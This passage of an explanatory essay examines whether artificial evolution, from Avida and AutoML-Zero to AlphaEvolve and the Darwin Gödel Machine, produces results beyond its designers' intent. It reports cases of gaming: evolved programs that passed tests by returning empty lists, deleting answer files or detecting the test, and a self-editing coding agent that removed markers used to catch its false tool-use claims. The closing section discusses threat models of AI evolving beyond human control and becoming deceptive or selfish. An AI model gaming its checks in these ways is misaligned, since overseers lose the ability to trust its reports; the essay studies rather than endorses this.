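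The estimate may be too low, because it leaves out the computing power needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings, which could be enormous. It may also be too high, because an experimenter could select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection acted mostly on other traits, such as resistance to disease. The estimate is also for reaching human intelligence, and a simulated world might keep producing new kinds of things with far less computing power. But more computing power helps only if the system still has new things it could evolve, so Avida with nine rewarded functions would level off on any computer.

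Evolution produced intelligence once with 10⁴¹ operations, but the same amount might not be enough to produce it again. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained why in 2012. Whether intelligence evolves on one in ten suitable planets or one in a trillion, everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Our own existence is therefore biased evidence about how easily evolution produces intelligence, and rerunning Earth's history might take a trillion attempts to produce it again.

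Octopuses and crows provide evidence that is less biased by the fact that we exist. They evolved considerable intelligence separately from our own ancestors, and we would be here even if they had not. This suggests that the step from simple nervous systems to clever animals is not extraordinarily unlikely. But octopuses and humans share an ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago, so their example doesn't show how unlikely the earlier steps were, such as the origin of the cell with a nucleus.

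## How much of the result comes from the human designer?

People set up every experiment in artificial evolution, so a sceptic can accept all the results and still credit them to the experimenters. How fair that is depends on what the experimenters supplied. They may have chosen any of the following:

- the goal, usually in the form of a fitness function
- the encoding, which is the language or format of the candidates and limits what evolution can express
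- the variation operators, such as mutation and crossover, and how often they act
- the starting program, which may be handwritten, random or empty
- the environment, including the tasks, the tests and any simulated physics
- the runs to report

The last choice, which runs to report, is easy to overlook. Readers can learn little from one impressive run unless they know how many runs failed, so it matters that Lenski's team also reported the Avida populations that never evolved EQU.

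### From a known answer to no score

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins gave the best-known example of a program that contains its own answer. It evolves a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", starting from 28 random characters. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰, so guessing whole strings at random is hopeless. The program copies its current string many times with occasional errors, keeps the copy that most resembles the target, and repeats. One run reached the target in 43 generations.

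Dawkins's program shows, as he intended, that selection is much faster than pure chance when small gains accumulate. But it can only arrive at the phrase he typed in, because it compares every copy with that phrase. He called the model misleading in this respect, since natural evolution has no distant target.

Lenski's team specified less, rewarding any program that performed EQU, however it did so. According to *Once again, desperately dissing Avida*, a post on the science blog The Panda's Thumb, the 23 successful populations performed EQU in 23 different ways, and none matched the team's handwritten version.

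| System | What people specified | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Weasel program | The exact 28 characters | The order in which the characters become correct |
| Avida with nine rewards | The functions, the rewards and a self-copying ancestor | The programs that perform the functions |
| Tierra | A language and a self-copying ancestor, but no score | What the descendants do, including parasitism |
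| BFF soup | A language and a way of pairing programs, but no ancestor or score | Whether anything copies itself, and how |

Human choices still matter in the last row. Someone who understands the language can make self-replicators far easier to find, for example by tuning the byte frequencies by hand, as in Knierim's experiments.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, Ada Lovelace wrote that the machine could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Sceptics make the same general complaint about evolutionary programs, arguing that whatever they produce was already contained in the programmer's instructions.

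Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in his 1950 paper. He wrote that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out all the consequences of what he had told them to do. He thought the objection falsely assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He also asked how anyone could be sure that their own original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what went on inside it.

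Computer science has since strengthened Turing's point. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, cite the result that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. So a programmer may not know what their program will do. But surprise also depends on the observer, as Lehman and colleagues accept, and careless programmers are surprised more often than careful ones.

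A weaker version of Lovelace's objection is correct that the output still follows from the instructions and the random seed, but this doesn't show that a human designed the output. A falling stone's path also follows from its starting position and the laws of physics, and nobody concludes that someone designed it.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem that seems to give the sceptic more precise support. *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström, 2005) states it for a finite set *V* of candidates and a finite set *S* of possible scores. There are |*S*| to the power |*V*| ways to give every candidate a score, and each is a different problem. A search method tries one candidate at a time, using the results so far to choose the next untried one. Averaged over all the problems, the probability of getting any particular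 set of results in the first *k* tries is the same for every search method. So on average no method finds a high score sooner than blind guessing.

To see why, suppose three candidates each score 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. A method gets two tries to find a 1. It fails only if both tries score 0, which happens in two of the eight problems, whichever candidates it tries. Every method therefore succeeds in three quarters of the problems, even if it uses the first score to choose the second candidate.

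Häggström explains that averaging over all problems amounts to giving each candidate an independent random score, so the scores already seen don't help predict the rest. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all methods do equally well on a smaller set of problems if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling any problem's scores among its candidates always gives another problem in the set. When the eight-bit strings are scored by their number of 1s, strings that differ in one bit have similar scores, but after a shuffle the best string could differ from the worst by only one bit. A set that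 contains only problems with similar scores for similar strings therefore fails the condition. Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet it.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says the theorems were never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely. But he also warns that showing real problems are not spread evenly does not by itself show which method to use on them. If each win is weighted by its size, a method that deliberately moves towards worse scores beats one that moves towards better scores on as many problems as it loses. A method does well only when it fits the problems it is used on, so it is reasonable to ask where the fit came from.

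### The intelligent-design argument

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of having had a designer. In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, he argued correctly that blind search could never find the DNA of a complex animal. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and the number of possible sequences of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. By the no free lunch theorem, no other method does better when averaged over all possible fitness functions. Dembski concluded that either nature's fitness function is like the average one and evolution fails, or it is special and a designer must have arranged it.

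With Robert Marks and Winston Ewert, Dembski turned this into a criticism of evolutionary programs. The three men measure a program's "active information" as log₂(*q*/*p*), where *p* is the chance that blind search succeeds and *q* is the chance that the program does. Five thousand blind guesses have about a 1 in 2¹²¹ chance of finding Dawkins's phrase, so a program that almost always finds it in 5,000 guesses has about 121 bits of active information.

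Active information seems a fair measure of what Dawkins put into the weasel program. But the formula only compares two success rates, so it can't show who or what caused the difference. A stream reaches the valley floor far more reliably than it would if each drop moved at random, so by this formula it has active information too.

Häggström disputes both halves of Dembski's argument. Similar genomes tend to have similar fitness, which Häggström calls clustering. If nature's fitness function were instead like the average one, changing a single letter in a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as writing a new genome at random. Everyone carries new mutations, so we would all be dead. Clustering helps evolution because the neighbours of a good genome are better than average places to look for another. It doesn't require a designer, since similar causes often have similar effects throughout nature.

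Working programs also cluster to some extent. More than a third of the mutated programs that Schulte's team tested passed, whereas without clustering they would have passed about as often as random text. People designed the programming languages, but mostly without trying to make mutation easier.

This reply defeats the claim that mathematics rules evolution out. Häggström grants that clustering alone does not guarantee that evolution will reach the highest peaks, so how far it can get is still a question for experiments. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) adds that natural evolution almost certainly exploits the structure of its own problems. A programmer who copies its methods can't assume that they will work as well on an "unnatural" problem.

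### The dispute over Avida

Avida is a harder case than the weasel program because nobody gave it a finished program to copy. Ewert, Dembski and Marks argued in 2009 that its designers had supplied the information in another form, by rewarding simpler functions on the way to EQU. They also reported that a simpler evolutionary method, given the same prior knowledge, reached EQU using far fewer instructions. Mind Matters' *Can computers simply evolve greater intelligence?* similarly argues, for a general audience, that Avida's designers only moved the design into the environment and the handwritten ancestor.

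*Evolving Complex Stuff*, published on The Panda's Thumb, had already answered an earlier version of this complaint. Dembski had objected that the experiment presupposed "the very point at issue" by assuming that simple functions could lead to complex ones. *Evolving Complex Stuff* replied that the experiment tested this assumption, since EQU might not have appeared even with the simpler functions rewarded.

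In 2014 Ewert objected that the Avida team chose a feature because it would be evolvable, when the real question is whether natural features are evolvable. This has some force as a point about biology, because the experiment shows that mutation and selection can build a complex function when useful steps lead to it, but not that such steps led to any particular organ. Ewert also argued that Avida's 26 instructions are too simple to count as the parts of an irreducibly complex system, since chance could supply them too easily. The Panda's Thumb points to the populations that were rewarded only for EQU, the complex function. EQU never appeared in any of them, though it should have appeared in some if chance were enough.

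The designers' choice of reward size strongly affected the result. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* reports that no new logic functions evolved in Avida when mutations changed fitness by about 7.5% or less, far below the gains Lenski's team had offered. The choice of which simpler functions to reward mattered much less, since no single one was essential.

### AutoML-Zero

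Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to reduce the human share on purpose. The team, at Google, evolved complete machine-learning algorithms, which are programs that learn from examples. The first programs contained no instructions at all, but the team had fixed a good deal in advance:

- Every program had three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers.
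- A handwritten loop ran these parts on the training examples, one example at a time, and then scored the predictions on other examples.
- The programs could use 65 mathematical operations, all of a kind that people typically learn by high school. The team left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.
- A mutation could add or remove an instruction, change one of its inputs, outputs or constants, or replace a whole part with random instructions. Early trials of crossover had not helped.
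- The main task was to tell apart two kinds of object in small pictures.

In the main experiment, the evolved algorithm beat a standard two-layer neural network in 13 of 20 runs. The best evolved algorithm classified 84.1% of new pictures correctly, against 82.2% for the network and 77.7% for a simpler method. It calculated a gradient, scaled it to a fixed length, added noise to its input, and made predictions with the sum of the weights from every step of training. Researchers already knew these techniques, but the team had not supplied any of them as building blocks.

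Backpropagation evolved in a narrower experiment, although it sounds like a more impressive result. The team allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs, fixed the length of each part of the program to match a known solution, and used networks of that type to generate the examples. When there was only one task, the evolved program stored the right weights. When there were 100 tasks, each with different weights, evolution produced a 14-instruction program that learned them by backpropagation. The team had set conditions that strongly favoured this answer but had not written it into the program.

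Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* quotes a news report in *Science* about AI programs that "improve generation after generation without human input". This is true only during a run. Besides making all the choices listed above, Real and colleagues picked the best of the 20 candidates and retuned its constants. They also generally had to rewrite by hand any lines that gave a good value only by coincidence. They claimed "minimal human input" and acknowledged an "implicit bias" in their set-up. For instance, the programs handled one example at a time, so they could not evolve methods that work on batches.

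The same Mind Matters article quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argued in 2018 that progress in evolving software came mostly from greater computing power, much as it would in a random search. AutoML-Zero is evidence against that. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest tasks, and the gap grew as tasks became harder, until random search found nothing. Both searches used the same operations and tasks, so the difference must have come from mutation and selection.

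In another experiment, the team started from the evolved network and changed only the conditions. With 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved programs that added noise inside the network, a known remedy for scarce data. With 800 examples, none did. The team chose how much data to provide but did not ask for noise.

### Meeting the score and defeating the intention

Lehman and colleagues collected many cases in which the results were not what the designers wanted, which suggests that the results did not come straight from the designers. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but tall, rigid creatures evolved that gained speed by falling over. To prevent this, he had to let each creature settle before the scoring began.

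GenProg, the program-repair system, produced similar results. In one experiment it had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The evolved repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which the scoring program gave every candidate full marks.

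Some unexpected solutions were legitimate. Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk with each foot on the ground for a set share of the time. They assumed the robot couldn't walk if no foot ever touched the ground. But a simulated robot evolved to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

It is harder to credit the designer in a case from Avida. Charles Ofria, one of its developers, wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test and copied themselves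 faster afterwards. He finally compared each program with its ancestors as it ran.

Sims had at least asked for speed, but Ofria had built his test to prevent the outcome that evolved. These stories don't show how often such outcomes occur, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. But one clear case is enough to refute the claim that evolutionary programs can do only what their designers intend.

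### Where the line is disputed

Designing the conditions therefore differs from designing the outcome, but people disagree about how specific the conditions can be before the difference disappears. Meester (2009), in *Simulation of biological evolution and the NFL theorems*, rejects intelligent design and agrees with Häggström about nature. Yet he calls simulations like Lenski's "intrinsically teleological", meaning that they aim at a goal from the start. He argues that if only a tiny share of possible programs score well, a search can reach them only if someone has fitted the method to the fitness function with the goal in mind. Unexpected routes and solutions do not change his view, since a program that searches for a three-letter word also finds the letters in an unpredictable order and may come across a better word on the way.

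Meester is right that Lenski's team chose the goal. But a method can fit a problem well without foresight, as Häggström's clustering shows, and Avida's copying and mutation were not specific to EQU. Meester's argument also covers only searches for a special target, so it does not apply to the parasites in Tierra, where Ray set no target.

The disagreement is sharpest over cases such as EQU and the AutoML-Zero algorithms, in which people chose the function and evolution produced the program. A customer who specifies the load a bridge must carry has not designed the bridge, which is a reason to doubt a sceptic's claim that people designed the new function when they decided to reward it.

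## What changes when a language model proposes the variations?

In Avida and AutoML-Zero, every mutation was a random edit, and most random edits do nothing useful. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the edits instead. These models were trained on huge amounts of human-written code, so they can often produce plausible changes. People still choose the test, and a program still keeps the candidates that do best on it.

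AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its steps:

1. A programmer writes instructions for the task, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
2. The system picks earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
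3. Language models reply with changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed programs and scores them.
5. The system stores the top-ranked programs that work correctly and goes back to step 2.

If the prompt includes several good programs, the model can combine ideas from all of them in one reply. Many systems also preserve variety with a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into cells by features such as length and keeps only the best program in each cell. A long program then competes only with other long ones, so it may survive to become the parent of something better.

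*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports new mathematical constructions that AlphaEvolve found, says this loop "mimics natural selection". The selection is similar, but the variation differs because the prompt describes the task and asks for an improvement, which makes useful changes more likely than they would be among random mutations. Turing described something similar in 1950, when he expected the experimenter to trace a weakness and think of a mutation to fix it.

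### Larger changes that still work

Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues, then at OpenAI, introduced the idea in 2022 in *Evolution through Large Models*. In one test, they planted up to five bugs in a short program and gave each method a single edit to fix them all. Random changes to the syntax tree almost never fixed several bugs, because multiple independent changes had to be right at once. Random mutation has trouble crossing the valley in Jump for the same reason. The language model's success rate fell much more slowly as the number of bugs grew.

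In their main experiment, a language model edited Python programs that build simulated walking robots, starting from handwritten examples. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) says this work was the first to show that evolution using a language model's edits can solve tasks unlike those in the model's training data.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how reliable the edits are. They took 36 prompts that had led to a new best program and ran each one ten more times. For the median prompt, all ten replies ran and the evaluator accepted them. Only 36.8% of the random edits in Schulte's experiments left a program that still passed its tests. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since running is easier than passing every test and these prompts had already produced a success, but the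 difference is large.

The language model's edits can also be large. In one of Pelleriti's examples from a geometry task, a single edit replaced a 14-sided polygon with two concentric seven-sided ones. A random mutation would have to change many numbers in a coordinated way to do that.

### From cap sets to matrix multiplication

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in December 2023, applied the method to open problems in mathematics. One was the cap set problem, where the goal is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. Lines can wrap around the edges of the grid. In eight dimensions the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512. The language model varied only the function that sets the order in which the program tries points, and people had written the rest.

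AlphaEvolve can change much larger pieces of code. Its most widely reported result concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that two 2×2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. For arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, researchers already had a method that takes 47.

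Saving one multiplication in 49 matters a little more for large matrices, because the method can be applied to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which take six levels of blocks, the number of multiplications falls by about 12%, to (48/49)⁶ of the original number, though additions and moving data also take time.

AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method originally used complex numbers even for real matrices, which is a drawback because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found a change of coordinates that turns the method into one that uses only fractions. They also note that someone had announced a similar 48-multiplication result earlier, so AlphaEvolve may not have been first. *Complex to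 Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) gives another version with fractions, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives one with better numerical accuracy.

This is a real mathematical result, but a weak candidate for a change in kind. The new method does the same job as earlier ones with one fewer multiplication, and mathematicians already had a general description that covers every method of this type. AlphaEvolve searched among those methods more effectively. Other groups can now do similar work. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

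### How much of the progress is new structure

A better score doesn't show what kind of change produced it, so Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four such systems on six mathematical problems and ten programming contest problems. Each run had 100 rounds of proposals. They had a language model classify every edit, and a person who could not see the model's classifications checked a sample of 200 edits.

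The most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical settings, but edits that changed the structure of the algorithm had about 1.5 times the odds of raising the score. Much of the effort was wasted, because about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

To test how much tuning alone could achieve, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and adjusted their numerical settings with a standard optimisation method, using only 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run. In the contests, two of the four systems often improved on the public tests without improving on the hidden ones. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests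 even though its public score rose. They also cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

The best program was typically only six edits from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests. In Avida, the first programs to perform EQU were 51 to 721 steps from their ancestor. One edit by a language model can change a program as much as many small mutations, so fewer steps need not mean less change. But fewer steps give selection less opportunity to build things up gradually, and more of the result probably comes from what the model had learned in training.

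Replaying the prompts that led to breakthroughs almost never reproduced the original program, but in the median case the replies recovered 76% of its score. The breakthroughs were therefore not mainly flukes, since the same model with the same prompt could usually write a different program that achieved most of the original's score.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve improves programs for other tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, instead applies the loop to a coding agent, a program that lets a language model use tools such as a file editor to work on software. The system picks an agent from its archive and has that agent edit its own code. It then tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if the agent can still edit code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program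 that would change itself only after proving the change beneficial, whereas the newer system relies on tests.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The language model did not change, so the gains came from the code around it. For example, later agents had more precise tools for editing files, and some produced several solutions and picked the best.

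The team ran two controls. One kept the original agent as the editor throughout, so improvements in coding could not improve later edits. The other dropped the archive and always built on the latest agent. Both did worse than the full system. This suggests that the system had become better at changing itself, and that keeping older agents as possible parents helped.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that cast doubt on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used selection of SWE-bench tasks. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the problems it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. Memorised answers can't easily explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%, because it used the same frozen model at the start and the end, although a better agent might help the model recall more. But the faults make a score of 50% hard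 to interpret.

The system also found ways to cheat. When the team tried to reduce agents' false claims of having used a tool, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them. GenProg's empty list had passed its tests similarly.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer than most systems to passing the test about new ways of generating variation, because the program that wrote the edits also changed, and those changes affected later edits. But people had fixed the archive, the rule for choosing parents and the tests, and the system could not alter any of them.

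Several systems have gone further since. Pelleriti and colleagues included EvoX (2026), which adjusts its own search strategy during a run. Group-Evolving Agents (2026) evolves groups of agents whose members share experience, but researchers designed this change in the unit of selection. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey by Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues that has not yet been peer-reviewed, finds that such systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make the next ones. It finds no evidence yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

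### Evolution that isn't blind

ASI-Evolve (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applies a similar loop to AI research. It varies the structure of AI models, the data they learn from and the methods that train them. A store of human knowledge informs each round of proposals, and a separate component draws lessons from the results. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that its changes to the attention mechanism, one part of a language model, raised the score on a standard test by 0.97 points, while a human design had raised it by 0.34. These figures compare the size of the gains, not their speed, although New Atlas calls the result nearly three times faster.

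The article opens by describing a model that "evolves" on its own. But Xu Weixian, one of the model's makers, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, in an interview that New Atlas quotes, that the team did not pursue "blind evolution" without human guidance, because people always proposed the initial purpose and the core ideas. In his view, the system explores quickly in a direction that people have chosen.

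### Programs at war

Researchers have also used language models in worlds where success depends on the other inhabitants. Kumar and colleagues used Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a circular memory of about 8,000 cells. The warriors take turns running one instruction each, and any warrior can overwrite any cell. A warrior usually loses because it tries to run an instruction that an opponent wrote into memory to stop it.

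The team first had a small language model evolve one warrior against each of 294 human-designed ones. A warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of the human designs on average. After evolution, 96.3% of the human designs could be beaten or tied by at least one evolved warrior. The comparison is unequal because evolution made far more attempts, but it shows that testing and selection added a great deal to what the model could write unaided. The evolved warriors were still specialists, and each could beat or tie with only 27.9% of the human designs on average.

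In each round of the main experiment, the team evolved a new warrior to defeat the winners of earlier rounds, so the opponents kept changing. Biologists call this kind of pressure the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The team repeated the process from 96 different starting warriors.

The warriors got steadily better at beating human designs they had not faced before, and one of the best defeated about 80% of them. Warriors from separate runs also behaved more and more alike, and their behaviour changed more slowly over time. Their code stayed as varied as before, so different programs were carrying out similar strategies. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

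So the warriors' behaviour converged, although the trend was weak enough that it appeared only when the team combined many runs. The setup caused part of the slowdown in behavioural change, because each warrior had to beat a growing list of predecessors, and each new opponent changed the task less than the one before. That doesn't explain why separate runs became more alike. They all used the same language model, whose tendencies may have contributed, but the code stayed varied, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

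Core War also has a set goal. The experimenters wrote a fitness function that divides points among the surviving warriors at every time step. In a fight between two warriors, each gets 1 point if both survive to the end. If one destroys the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 and the loser 0.5. Unlike Tierra's programs, a warrior enters the next round only if a separate program scores and keeps it.

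### Agents without a task

*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to having no goal. It describes a grid of 50 by 50 squares inhabited by 20 agents, all controlled by the same frozen language model. They have to eat to survive, and none can live longer than 100 time steps. An agent can spend energy to produce an offspring, which inherits its personality traits with random changes. Agents can also send messages and leave texts that others can read, edit or destroy. In the main version, the instructions give them very little guidance beyond the rules of the world, and no score affects what happens.

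The agents wrote notes about food, plans for dividing up territory, shared guides and political manifestos. Another language model, which had no influence on the world, rated how new each text was compared with everything written earlier in the same run and traced which texts had drawn on which. The table shows averages from five runs of each version, each lasting at most 3,000 time steps.

| Version of the world | Time steps before the run ended | Texts per agent | Texts rated highly novel |
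|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.21% |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 | 0.19% |
| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 1.06% |
| Agents cannot see existing texts | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.12% |

Agents instructed to be creative wrote a lot, but they neglected food and offspring and soon died out. In every version, most texts scored zero for novelty, but new texts built extensively on old ones. In the main version, the longest chain of descent averaged 175 texts, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. *TerraLingua* takes this combination of rare novelty and long chains as evidence of open-ended cultural evolution, and compares it to how human technology develops.

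That seems too strong. The long chains show that the agents kept elaborating on earlier texts, but the novelty shares cover whole runs, so they don't show whether anything new was still appearing at the end. The ratings also depend on the order of events. A text that said only "Hello, I'm alive!" received the top score of 5, because nothing came before it. And the agents were bound to have shorter chains when they could not see existing texts, so that version of the world is a weak control.

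The most striking texts, such as manifestos against central command, are also something a language model could have learned from human writing. In Tierra, by contrast, nothing in the ancestor's code described parasites. *TerraLingua* also likens its communities, which divided labour and kept shared records, to the major transitions. But none of these communities reproduced as a whole, so there was no new unit of selection. Written texts did give the agents a second way to pass on information, but the researchers had built that in.

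### Who designs the change

A sceptic has two good reasons to credit people with these results. First, people choose the problem and the evaluator, which can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Second, the model that proposes the changes learned from human writing, so a clever change may come from a textbook or someone's published code, whereas biological mutation has no such source of ideas.

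Even so, no person designs the individual change. AlphaEvolve's 48 products came from a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. The language models improved that program, but neither they nor anyone at Google DeepMind worked out the products directly. The human contribution was large and indispensable, but at least two steps away from the result.

The language model may itself count as a designer, because it can use information about a program's weaknesses to propose a specific remedy, which no mutation in Avida could do. If it is one, these systems are poor evidence of what blind variation and selection can achieve, but stronger evidence against the sceptic's conclusion that machines change in kind only if *people* design the change.

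The same point applies to research on AI. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own measure and its own models to make the ratings, and people supervise the work, so it is uncertain how much Claude contributes to the design of its successors. To the extent that the figure is right, people are supervising some design decisions that they used to make themselves.

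## Could AI systems evolve outside human direction?

Researchers can switch off Tierra, Avida or AlphaEvolve at any time, and the programs inside cannot continue elsewhere. AI systems would evolve outside human direction only if they kept spreading and changing whether or not anyone wanted them to. In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in *PNAS* that such systems may soon emerge. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry developed the idea of major transitions with Maynard Smith. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, is about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

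Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the goal and control which systems get copied, as they do with AlphaEvolve. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a goal, and whatever is good at spreading becomes common, as in Tierra. They expect an ecosystem of AI to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, because these have appeared even in very simple digital worlds.

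A system could do harm in this way without matching human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple but manipulates the mammals it infects. Müller and colleagues therefore think human-level intelligence may be the wrong milestone to watch. They care more about the level of complexity at which evolution can keep producing more, which is close to the threshold von Neumann was looking for.

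### Passing on what was learned

A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built up at work, but an AI agent could pass on what it has learned, because a copy can include the notes in its memory and any changes that training has made to its weights. Biologists call passing on acquired traits Lamarckian inheritance, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought animals evolved this way. *Instrumental succession* compares the initial training of language models to it, since expressions that people use frequently become part of the model. But in that case the model inherits what people acquired rather than what an earlier model learned.

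Müller and colleagues also think an AI system could add ready-made parts to itself. Bacteria do this when they pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from an unrelated lineage instead of waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model could predict what it needs to copy itself and survive, then find code that meets those needs and add it. Computer scientists have no good equivalent of gene transfer for random programs, but a model that can read code is more likely to choose a part that fits.

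Such a lineage might change much faster than a biological one, but it might be less Darwinian. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that natural selection explains less when lineages swap parts freely and when new variants arrive in large, planned leaps. An AI system that planned its own successors would use foresight, so they see no reason to expect the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce. This is a fair point about what such systems would be like, but it doesn't help the sceptic much, because the change would still come from something other than people.

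*Evolvable AI* argues that a major transition is possible because both the units that evolve and the material that carries heredity would be new. Whether this would count as a major transition depends on the definition. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey distinguishes changes in how information is stored and passed on from changes that also create a higher-level unit of selection. Agents that pass on what they learn could be an example of the first kind of change, but they would not form a higher-level unit just by multiplying. The contagious cancer cells of Tasmanian devils also multiply without forming one.

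### Breeding without a wild population

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition among firms is already a selective force. He relied on biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in reproduction, and heredity. AI systems differ, some do better in the market, and developers carry features of the successful systems into later ones. Natural selection usually favours selfish organisms, so Hendrycks expected it to favour selfish AI systems that would eventually dominate people.

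Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they reject the conclusion. The conditions are the same for selection by a breeder and selection by a harsh winter, but the results can be opposite. People have bred many dogs for obedience, often by killing dogs that attacked people or keeping them from breeding. By the usual definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that definition, AI systems are more domesticated than house cats, most of which choose their own mates. GPT-5, for example, did not come about because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild and left varied copies of itself.

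Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders have selected dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

Müller and colleagues replied in their paper that people bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which did not affect anyone's ability to control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might. In July 2026 Boudry answered in a *PNAS* letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, and he gives a longer version in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* His counterexample is chess computers, which far outplay any human after decades of selection for skill and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it is a weak test of what happens when developers select agents that write software and use the internet.

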